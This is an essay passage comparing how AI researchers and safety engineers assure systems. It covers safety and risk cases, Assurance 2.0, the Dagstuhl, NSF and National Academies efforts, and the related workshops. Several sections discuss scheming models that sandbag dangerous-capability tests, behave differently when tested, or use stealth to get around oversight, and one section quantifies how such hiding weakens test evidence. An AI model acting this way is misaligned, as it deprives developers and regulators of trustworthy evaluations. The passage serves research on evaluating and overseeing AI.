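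The dispute over risk cases is mostly about terminology. Clymer and colleagues want something like a trial, in which one document argues that the system is safe and another, the risk case, argues that it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend arguing for the opposite conclusion, but they call these arguments "counter-cases".

To show what they want instead, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case with two hazardous events. In one, a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developers describe what they did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

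They also explain how developers would handle the remaining risk of weapons. Developers cannot remove every relevant text from such large training data, so they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add a second safeguard because this training is imperfect. A named person then decides whether to accept the risk that is left or pay for further measures.

This procedure makes somebody responsible for the decision and answers MIRI's complaint that companies do not state the remaining risk, but it does not strengthen the evidence. Feakins and colleagues take their evidence from published research, much of which tests the kinds of safeguards AI companies already use, and they do not estimate how much risk remains.

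### Low confidence and narrow boundaries

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that red-teaming gives very low confidence. Their criticism applies directly to inability arguments, which also depend on trying inputs and observing the results. They also reject the idea that companies can reach the necessary confidence by doing more of the same tests. In their experience, moving from an everyday system to a critical one requires different methods of development and justification.

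They have developed a stricter form of safety case, called Assurance 2.0. Each step of the argument should normally be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the smaller claims are. Reviewers look for defeaters, and developers have to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. Goemans and colleagues do not meet this standard, because they leave several defeaters open and assume they have identified every important reason why a test might underestimate the model.

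Capability tests can provide better evidence than ordinary red-teaming. If a model still fails a task after being trained on worked solutions, Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods in those solutions. By the 3/p rule, a model that fails 300 randomly chosen tasks of one kind probably solves fewer than 1 percent of such tasks. The main remaining doubt is whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

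Bloomfield and Rushby also think that companies and governments define the system too narrowly. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to assess severe risks from their most advanced models. Bloomfield and Rushby read these commitments as focusing on malicious users of hypothetical future systems. They would expand the system to include the ordinary products that contain a frontier model, the people who adapt to those products, and the infrastructure that delivers them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers without an attack. A bad update to a widely used AI model could also affect all its users at once.

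Inability arguments do not cover small harms that add up to a large one. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice in one of every million conversations will do so 100 times a day if it has 100 million conversations a day.

AI researchers can reply that they narrowed the subject deliberately. Buhl and colleagues restrict their paper to catastrophic risks because companies' frameworks do, and say that safety cases could also cover other risks. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but a company would be misleading people if it presented a case about catastrophic risks as a case that its product is safe.

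### A model that behaves differently when tested

Some AI researchers think they can learn little from safety engineering about the risk that worries them most. Engineers usually deal with complicated machines made of parts they understand. A frontier model is a single component that nobody fully understands, and it might work against the people who test it. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues) defines scheming as knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A scheming model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

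Engineers have encountered software that behaves differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. People had written that behaviour into the code, where investigators could look for it. A trained model, however, might develop such behaviour without anyone intending it, and no reviewer can find it by reading the weights. Standard hazard analysis does not include a method for lowering confidence in a test result to account for this possibility.

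The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that their tests would reveal it 95 percent of the time if the model tried its best. After the model fails the tests, the probability that it has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2 percent.

If there is a 30 percent chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the same test result leaves a 7.7 percent probability that the model has the ability. Even perfect tests would leave 7.0 percent, because they would still miss an ability that the model hid. More tests of the same kind therefore cannot bring the risk down to Clymer and colleagues' example of 0.1 percent.

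Goemans and colleagues rely on fine-tuning to address sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Training a model on correct solutions should make it hard for the model to keep failing. They accept that this could go wrong if the examples are poor or if the model succeeds by a method the examples do not contain. In 2024 they considered sandbagging hypothetical and very unlikely in the models of the time, but developers have to make that judgement again for each more capable model.

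Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind test models for two abilities that they believe scheming requires. These are stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness, the ability of a model to reason about itself and its circumstances. A model that lacks these abilities should be unable to scheme successfully. But a model that has them might hide them, so a low score is ambiguous. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by tracking scores across successive models, because a model that hid its abilities from the start would have had to gain them suddenly, with no sign of them in earlier models.

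Engineers' existing methods can contribute more than the critics suggest. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear engineers define the worst earthquakes and floods a plant has to withstand, and also the worst attackers, which they call "design basis threats". Developers could similarly define the most capable scheming model their safeguards have to withstand. They would still need new evidence about whether a particular model exceeds that level of capability.

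Lee and colleagues identify two further difficulties. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare a model's output with, so they argue only that it is no worse than an existing system. And when a company builds on another company's model, that model may change without notice, so that the assessed version no longer exists. Software updates in cars raise a similar problem, but a car company knows when it has changed its own software.

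### "Paper safety"

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official review, recalled that in 2004 and 2005 contractors had declared the aircraft safe in a large amount of paperwork that missed obvious risks. The faults Haddon-Cave listed included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and an assumption from the start that it was safe. The result was a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The review recommended calling the documents "risk cases" to change how people thought about them.

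The Hazards Forum, a British industrial safety group, reports that safety cases for offshore installations are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

Other engineers doubt the method itself. Buhl and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson among critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. Bloomfield and Rushby defend the method but consider its main dangers to be complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes.

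There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work by Habli, who later co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They add that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce, and that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. But practitioners can more easily judge whether writing a safety case helped them find a flaw in their reasoning than whether it prevented a rare accident that might not have happened anyway.

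This weakens both sides' appeals to authority. AI researchers cannot assume that safety cases work just because nuclear plants use them. Feakins and colleagues are right that people who copy only part of a method cannot claim the original's record. But nobody knows how much of that record is due to the safety case, since nuclear plants also have inspectors, trained operators and a regulator who can refuse a licence.

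### Greenblatt's objection and the 2026 risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises an objection similar to Haddon-Cave's in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). Greenblatt expects that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will reason less honestly about its safety. The problem would be worse because a company would very likely continue even if it could not make a good case, so its staff would be justifying a decision already made.

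Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger. These would cover incidents of bad behaviour by models, security failures, broken commitments, and the views of relevant employees. Companies would also state where the evidence is too thin to rule out a risk, but they would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report, request further information, and say whether the company had removed anything important before publication.

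A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that the new name would have much effect, because staff who would leave a dangerous ability out of a safety case would probably leave it out of a risk report too. Greenblatt accepts that companies might play down their problems in either document but thinks it helps to ask for evidence on both sides. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's objection as further support for their criticism of how AI researchers use safety cases.

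That answer leaves out the burden of proof. With a safety case, a company that cannot show its model is safe should not release it. With a risk report, a lack of evidence might look like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on the developer, but expects companies would write bad safety cases and criticism of them would not lead to strong action. Greenblatt would therefore include an attempted safety case in the risk report and let reviewers criticise it.

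The disagreement depends largely on who can stop a release. British nuclear operators need the regulator to accept their safety case before they get a licence, so a bad one can prevent them from getting it. If the company is the only judge of its own case, Greenblatt's prediction is plausible, and a document that lays out the evidence is probably more useful than one written to defend a conclusion.

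Anthropic published its first risk report in 2026, under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 104-page report covers one type of catastrophic risk at a time, including sabotage by the company's own models, so readers can easily find the company's reasoning about a given danger. Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint about boundaries still applies, because readers learn nothing about a risk the company left off its list, not even whether the company ruled it out or never considered it.

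Neither type of document is enough for outsiders to verify a developer's claims. Brundage (2026) finds that they have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. An outside reviewer can find a gap in a published argument, but needs access to the company to find out whether the company left out an unfavourable test result.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

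Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about scheming, based on the tests by Phuong and colleagues. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the case using Assurance 2.0 and found substantial new concerns that affect its scope and how far a decision-maker can rely on it. They recommend external review because developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicts of interest.

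This review is some of the best evidence that the engineers' method is useful for frontier AI, because DeepMind had set out its reasoning and outsiders could identify specific weaknesses in it. But one review of one case does not show that the method makes a model safer. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and nobody reviewed a risk report in the same way for comparison.

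### Whether anyone understands the case

A well-made safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. In August 2026, some of the same researchers warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) that this no longer holds when companies are in a hurry and AI can write a convincing document. A company with a language model could produce in an afternoon as much paperwork as the Nimrod's contractors produced in many hours.

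Barrett and colleagues propose two additions to a safety case. The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is good enough for the decision. It identifies the simplifications in the argument and assesses whether each is "true enough" for the purpose. It also compares the case with outside sources and explains any disagreement.

The second is a Personal Understanding Statement by the person who makes the decision. It covers the system, the safety argument, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker must be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. Tests might include defending the case without AI help, or finding the mistake in a plausible but faulty AI-written text. The decision-maker also states what they do not understand and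 whether the decision depends on it. They may rely on an expert for some parts but must say why the expert deserves trust.

The researchers tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots for workplaces shared with people. The company wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, but the agent might be scheming. The researchers treated DeepMind's published safety case as a possible starting point for the company's own. They played the roles themselves and found that they could apply the method. Looking for gaps in their understanding also led them to change the system, the decision and the safety argument. They also tried the method on a harder case, the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty is much greater and the consequences of a mistake are far worse.

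They designed tests of personal understanding but did not give them to anyone, so it is unknown whether an executive could pass one or whether passing would lead to better decisions. The method could also turn into more paperwork. It requires human understanding, which conflicts with Lee and colleagues' proposal for software that would automatically update a safety case after each new test. Automatic updates would keep the document current, but a decision-maker who approved last month's version might not understand this month's.

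The robot company would also need information that it cannot normally get. Barrett and colleagues find that customers would benefit from a "component safety case", in which a frontier developer supports general claims about its model that customers can use in their own arguments. They report that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

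## What have joint workshops and studies settled?

In 2020 McDermid and Jia observed that safety engineers and AI researchers both hold regular "AI safety" events, but that attendance is too skewed for the two groups to reach a shared understanding. In their experience, safety engineers' work on learned components had little effect on AI researchers, while safety engineers struggled with the subtleties of machine learning. They partly blamed a lack of common terms, and proposed their three-layer model to help the two groups divide the work. Since then, organisers have tried several times to bring both groups together.

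### Who runs the workshops and who attends

McDermid helped to organise some of these events. SafeAI is a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its 2019 organisers came from a French technology institute, three universities and the aerospace company Lockheed Martin (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*). McDermid had joined them by the 2020 workshop, as had Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), in *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). In 2024, both also helped to organise AISafety, a similar workshop at another large AI conference. The other organisers included an employee of the engineering software company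 ANSYS (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*).

SafeAI's programmes were mixed too. In 2019, Peter Eckersley gave an invited talk on aligning AI with human values, and the first session was about planning for autonomous systems (dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019)). The best paper prize went to a method of detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network (CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019)). Three years later, Johnson (2022) gave an invited talk from a systems engineering viewpoint, arguing that AI that produces information, AI that controls equipment and AI that advises on decisions fail in different ways and need different safeguards.

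In *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, organisers Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) warned in their opening remarks that, with so many perspectives present, someone could probably criticise any of the papers harshly. They asked participants to be critical but constructive.

A workshop organised by people from both communities can still draw its audience mostly from one. SafeAI and AISafety take place at AI conferences, where most potential attendees are AI researchers. WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering, takes place at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety and reliability, and reached its eighth edition in September 2025 (*Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*). Each workshop probably draws most of its audience from the conference around it. The lists of organisers and talks show that people from both communities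 have worked together on these events for years, but they don't show who attended, so they are compatible with McDermid and Jia's remark.

Other events have broadened their topics but may not have brought the two communities together. SAIAD, a workshop on safe AI for computer vision, first covered only cars, then added aerospace, railways, robotics and medicine. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) made AI a theme of its symposium in York and advertised a seminar called "How Safety Culture has to Change With AI".

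### The Dagstuhl seminar of April 2024

In April 2024, 38 people spent most of a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussing how to assure self-driving cars, drones and robots. The four organisers, including Koopman, describe the discussions in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues).

Seventeen of the participants worked for companies, including Bosch, Siemens, Waymo, Nvidia and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes. One worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The organisers counted machine learning among the fields represented, but nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

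**Metrics.** The participants considered metrics so central that they held two parallel sessions on them. Both groups started from the view that safety is a property of a whole system. One group concluded that a "safety metric for ML" is a contradiction in terms, and that engineers should attach metrics to requirements instead of components. Burton's limit on how many times in a row a detector may be wrong is such a metric. The other group wanted metrics for learned components that lawmakers could write into regulations and that would imply that the vehicle is safe. These aims are compatible only if someone can work out how a component's performance affects the vehicle, and the participants had no general method for that.

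Some companies first drive a set distance without a crash while a safety driver sits in the car. They treat this record as evidence of the car's safety, remove the driver, and use further miles to extend their safety prediction. Some participants argued that a company could not sell a driverless car without first showing that it works with nobody at the wheel. Others thought this was marketing, and that a safety driver should stay in the car while the company is still building confidence.

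The early miles in the calculation measure the car and its safety driver together, and the driver may have prevented crashes. After a crash, the manufacturer may say it was a freak event, the car was not at fault, or the next software version has fixed the problem. The participants suggested using a strong safety case as the prior in a Bayesian calculation, much as Zhao and colleagues had proposed for self-driving cars. Engineers could also monitor individual claims in the safety case, so that a rising rate of missed detections would count against the safety case before anyone was hurt. The participants did not know how to allow for connections between the things being monitored.

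Two sessions differed on whether learned models need a new theory or more rigorous use of existing processes. Participants in the first argued that engineers know what can go wrong with conventional systems, and what to test, because hardware obeys physical laws and software obeys logical ones. They said nobody has a comparable theory for learned models, so for now these belong only in functions where failure is acceptable and engineers can learn from experience. The aviation committee's limit to level C fits this view. Participants in the second session reasoned that if safety is a property of the whole system, a learned component should not radically change how engineers work. They mostly wanted existing processes applied more rigorously, with some new methods for specific gaps, such as tracing requirements to training data.

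The participants saw surrounding a learned component with conventional ones as a way to gain confidence, particularly in aviation. But they pointed out that this gives up much of the benefit of a model that can generalise to new situations. They doubted that anyone could write a rule-based monitor for some learned components, and they had no settled rule for what a vehicle should do when the monitor and the model disagree. They thought research was needed to determine whether several unreliable learned components can make a reliable system. Some expected that engineers would establish the integrity of such systems by experiment rather than by following a rigorous process.

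The participants agreed with Koopman that a car's average accident rate is not enough to judge whether it is safe enough, because the average can hide negligent driving or a known mistake that the car repeats. They also wanted regulators to consider how uncertain a safety prediction is. Suppose one car will probably halve the number of deaths but might double it, while another will almost certainly reduce deaths by a quarter. A regulator could reasonably approve the second and ask for more data on the first. The participants did not agree on a number for either the risk or the uncertainty.

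They agreed most about formal methods. They doubted that anyone would manage to model large neural networks formally, but reported successful proofs about components that make decisions and plan paths. They recommended using formal methods mainly for monitors and other safeguards around the network.

The seminar also gives some support to Ladkin's complaints about standards committees. Participants had seen engineers and corporate representatives pursue conflicting interests on these committees. They also said people had used SAE's six levels of driving automation to influence policy, wrongly assuming that risk rises with each level. They thought risk was highest at the middle levels, where a car drives itself but still relies on a person.

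The seminar's organisers, Troubitsyna and colleagues, did not attribute opinions to individuals, so outsiders cannot tell whether machine learning specialists and safety engineers took different sides. The organisers also started from the premise that better algorithms alone cannot solve the safety problem. The participants' agreement that safety is a property of the whole system is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

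### The NSF workshop of February 2025

In 2023 and 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) selected researchers to work on rigorous safety methods for autonomous systems that learn, through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Most of the researchers came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. For a one-day workshop at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025, Alur also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models.

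*Science of Safe AI*, the workshop's report, lists about 80 participants, nearly all from universities. Only two gave a company as their employer, compared with almost half at Dagstuhl. The participants split into four groups to discuss how to define safety, design for it, analyse it, and defend systems against attack.

The group on definitions found three broad meanings of safety:

- **The state of the system.** A drone never hits the ceiling, or a car never exceeds the speed limit.
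- **Adversaries.** The system resists people who try to make it misbehave.
- **People.** Those who use the system can understand what it will do and where its limits are.

Under the third meaning, a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is unsafe. A certification engineer might agree, because the wrong reason may later produce a wrong answer, but would still ask what harm that wrong answer could do.

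The participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill in a frail person's home could cause a fall. Scale also matters, since a fleet of cars with the same faulty software endangers more people than one bad driver. Safety engineers would dispute little of this, but the agreement is more notable than the one at Dagstuhl because the group included people who work on language models, a field that often measures safety without specifying how a model will be used.

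The participants did not settle whether to seek worst-case proofs or statistical guarantees. Some worried that designing for an exaggerated worst case could make a system so cautious that it became less safe, like a car that brakes for every shadow. They also found statistical guarantees difficult to combine with conventional software, whose engineers usually verify that a property always holds.

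The report calls for cooperation between researchers in four fields: human interaction with AI, machine learning theory, large general-purpose models, and formal methods. Safety engineering isn't included. The participants mentioned two of its standards, UL 4600 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, but the proposed collaboration has no obvious place for people who analyse hazards or assemble safety cases. A researcher could follow this agenda and produce excellent proofs of a system's properties without anyone having shown how those properties relate to accidents.

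### The National Academies committee

The most formal of these efforts is a consensus study that the National Academies published on 22 October 2025. Consensus studies go through independent review, and their conclusions represent the Academies' position. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and also supported the NSF programme. George Pappas, who chaired the study committee, had attended the NSF workshop, which was held at Pappas's university. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not independent confirmation.

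The committee began with 11 members. Their biographies in the National Academies report say that Pappas works on control theory, robotics, formal methods and machine learning, and that Thomas Dietterich is one of the pioneers of machine learning. Several others study robots or aircraft, and two came from Microsoft and IBM. Fewer members came from established safety engineering. Werner Damm, a specialist in safety-critical embedded systems, resigned in July 2024. Robert Griffin, who directs product safety at IBM and chairs an international standards committee, stayed to the end.

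Fifteen outside experts briefed the committee, including Koopman, automated transport safety researcher Missy Cummings, and Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic. The National Academies list nobody from an aviation regulator. So the committee heard from both communities, but its own members knew more about building autonomous systems than about certifying them.

The National Academies committee considers its most important finding to be that the two communities need to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures. It describes "minimal interaction" between them and says they must begin a dialogue. The committee thinks machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, while safety engineers are sceptical of using AI models at all.

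The two communities had begun a dialogue before the National Academies study described it as "minimal". SafeAI's organisers had spent years on the problem, and Koopman helped to run the Dagstuhl seminar 18 months before the study appeared. "Minimal" may still be fair for the communities as a whole, but the study gives no survey or attendance figures to test it. The study calls for "bridge conferences" and lists meetings on robot learning, control and secure machine learning as useful examples, but not SafeAI or WAISE.

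### What the committee asks of each side

The committee wants a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar where two committee members explained why it is needed. Dietterich said that machine learning researchers usually care about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case in the most dangerous situations. Pappas added that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate until it is safe enough, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

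Both sides would have to change how they work:

| Subject | Machine learning researchers | Safety engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect examples to cover the planned conditions of use, instead of taking whatever exists | Write requirements for the data, as they do for other components |
| Uncertainty | Build models that report reliably how unsure they are about each input | Design systems that act safely on uncertain information |
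| Unfamiliar inputs | Build models that recognise when an input is beyond their competence | Set up a process to investigate new cases, retrain the model and validate it again |
| Testing | Create benchmarks that reflect the harm an error could do | Evaluate the whole system, including after it enters service |

The proposal for benchmarks shows how the two approaches could combine. The National Academies want each data set divided into scenarios, with a severity for the harm that could result in each. The model's risk would then be

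risk = Σ P(scenario) × P(error in that scenario) × severity.

Nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur, so developers would have to keep the risk below a limit for a range of possible frequencies.

Suppose detector A misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night, while detector B misses 3 percent by day and 4 percent at night. A daytime miss does 1 unit of harm and a night miss does 2, perhaps because drivers behind the car also react later. If 10 percent of pedestrians appear at night, the risk per 100 pedestrians is 2.9 units for A and 3.5 for B. If half appear at night, it is 10.5 for A and 5.5 for B. If the limit is 6 units and the night share could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, only B stays within the limit across the whole range.

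An ordinary benchmark with few night pictures would rank A first. But B misses three times as many people by day, and the Academies acknowledge that a model built to cope with every mixture may be very conservative and perform poorly. They suggest research on systems that adapt as conditions change, for example by switching between models. Someone still has to choose the scenarios, the severities and the limit. In conventional engineering, these choices come from a hazard analysis and a regulator.

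The committee also makes demands of manufacturers and regulators. It wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before wide use, instead of leaving investigators to find out after an accident. An independent body would analyse crashes and near misses, and companies would have to correct the causes in vehicles they had already sold. The committee also suggests a driving test for self-driving cars in varied light and weather, with simulations to cover the many situations a test track cannot reproduce. Examiners would keep changing the test so that companies could not design a car merely to pass it.

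### Why chatbots are missing

The committee limited its study to physical harm to people, property or the environment. According to the National Academies summary, it did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it accepts that their failure or misuse can also cause harm. It considers the debate about "AI safety", which includes privacy, fairness and economic inequality, to be broader and less well defined, but adds that these concerns deserve urgent attention. The study also excludes security and most questions about human operators.

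This choice let the committee use established definitions of harm and risk, and probably made consensus easier. It also left out the most heated part of the dispute. The committee heard from Anthropic but offers no view on whether a frontier developer's safety case is sound, or on how to assess a model that might behave differently when tested.

The boundary can be hard to apply. The same language model might write advertisements in one product and suggest drug doses in another, where a mistake could contribute to physical harm even though the model only produces text. The committee does discuss large general-purpose models as possible components of physical systems. It sees great potential in that use but finds that the models' performance falls short of safety standards.

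### Standards, courses and funding

The committee's terms of reference, which the National Academies reprint, allow it to issue findings and conclusions but not recommendations. It therefore identified ten research gaps and described what various groups need to do, without formally asking any agency or standards body to do it. Its influence is hard to trace, partly because it made no formal requests and partly because much of what it calls for was already under way.

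The committee expects ISO/IEC TS 22440 to become a foundation for several industries, but ISO and IEC had registered it as a project more than a year before the study appeared. The committee also wants graduate courses that combine machine learning, system safety and human factors. Carnegie Mellon University already had a course on building products with machine learning, and its textbook, *Machine Learning in Production*, was due out in April 2025, six months before the study. The chapter on *Safety* teaches students to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to make the surrounding system safe anyway.

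The workshop grew out of an NSF grant programme. The Academies now want a much larger American programme on "embodied AI" (AI that acts in the physical world), modelled on the effort that began around 2000 to combine computing with physical systems. NSF, the defence research agency DARPA and several other agencies funded that effort.

The study has at least entered the policy debate. In a March 2026 brief, the New Lines Institute (2026) cites it in arguing that policymakers should recognise that machine learning must be made safe for the world, even if doing so changes the technology so much that it becomes something new. The citation does not show that the study has changed any rule or budget.

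None of these meetings measured how far the two communities disagree. The Dagstuhl and NSF reports do not include counts of how many participants held each view, and a consensus study is meant to produce a common position. Interviews can help, but Rismani, Shelby and colleagues' 30 interviews covered only people who work on AI risks in industry. A more direct test would be to give safety engineers and machine learning developers the same system, intended use and evidence, and ask each of them separately whether they would approve the system and what further evidence would change their answer.
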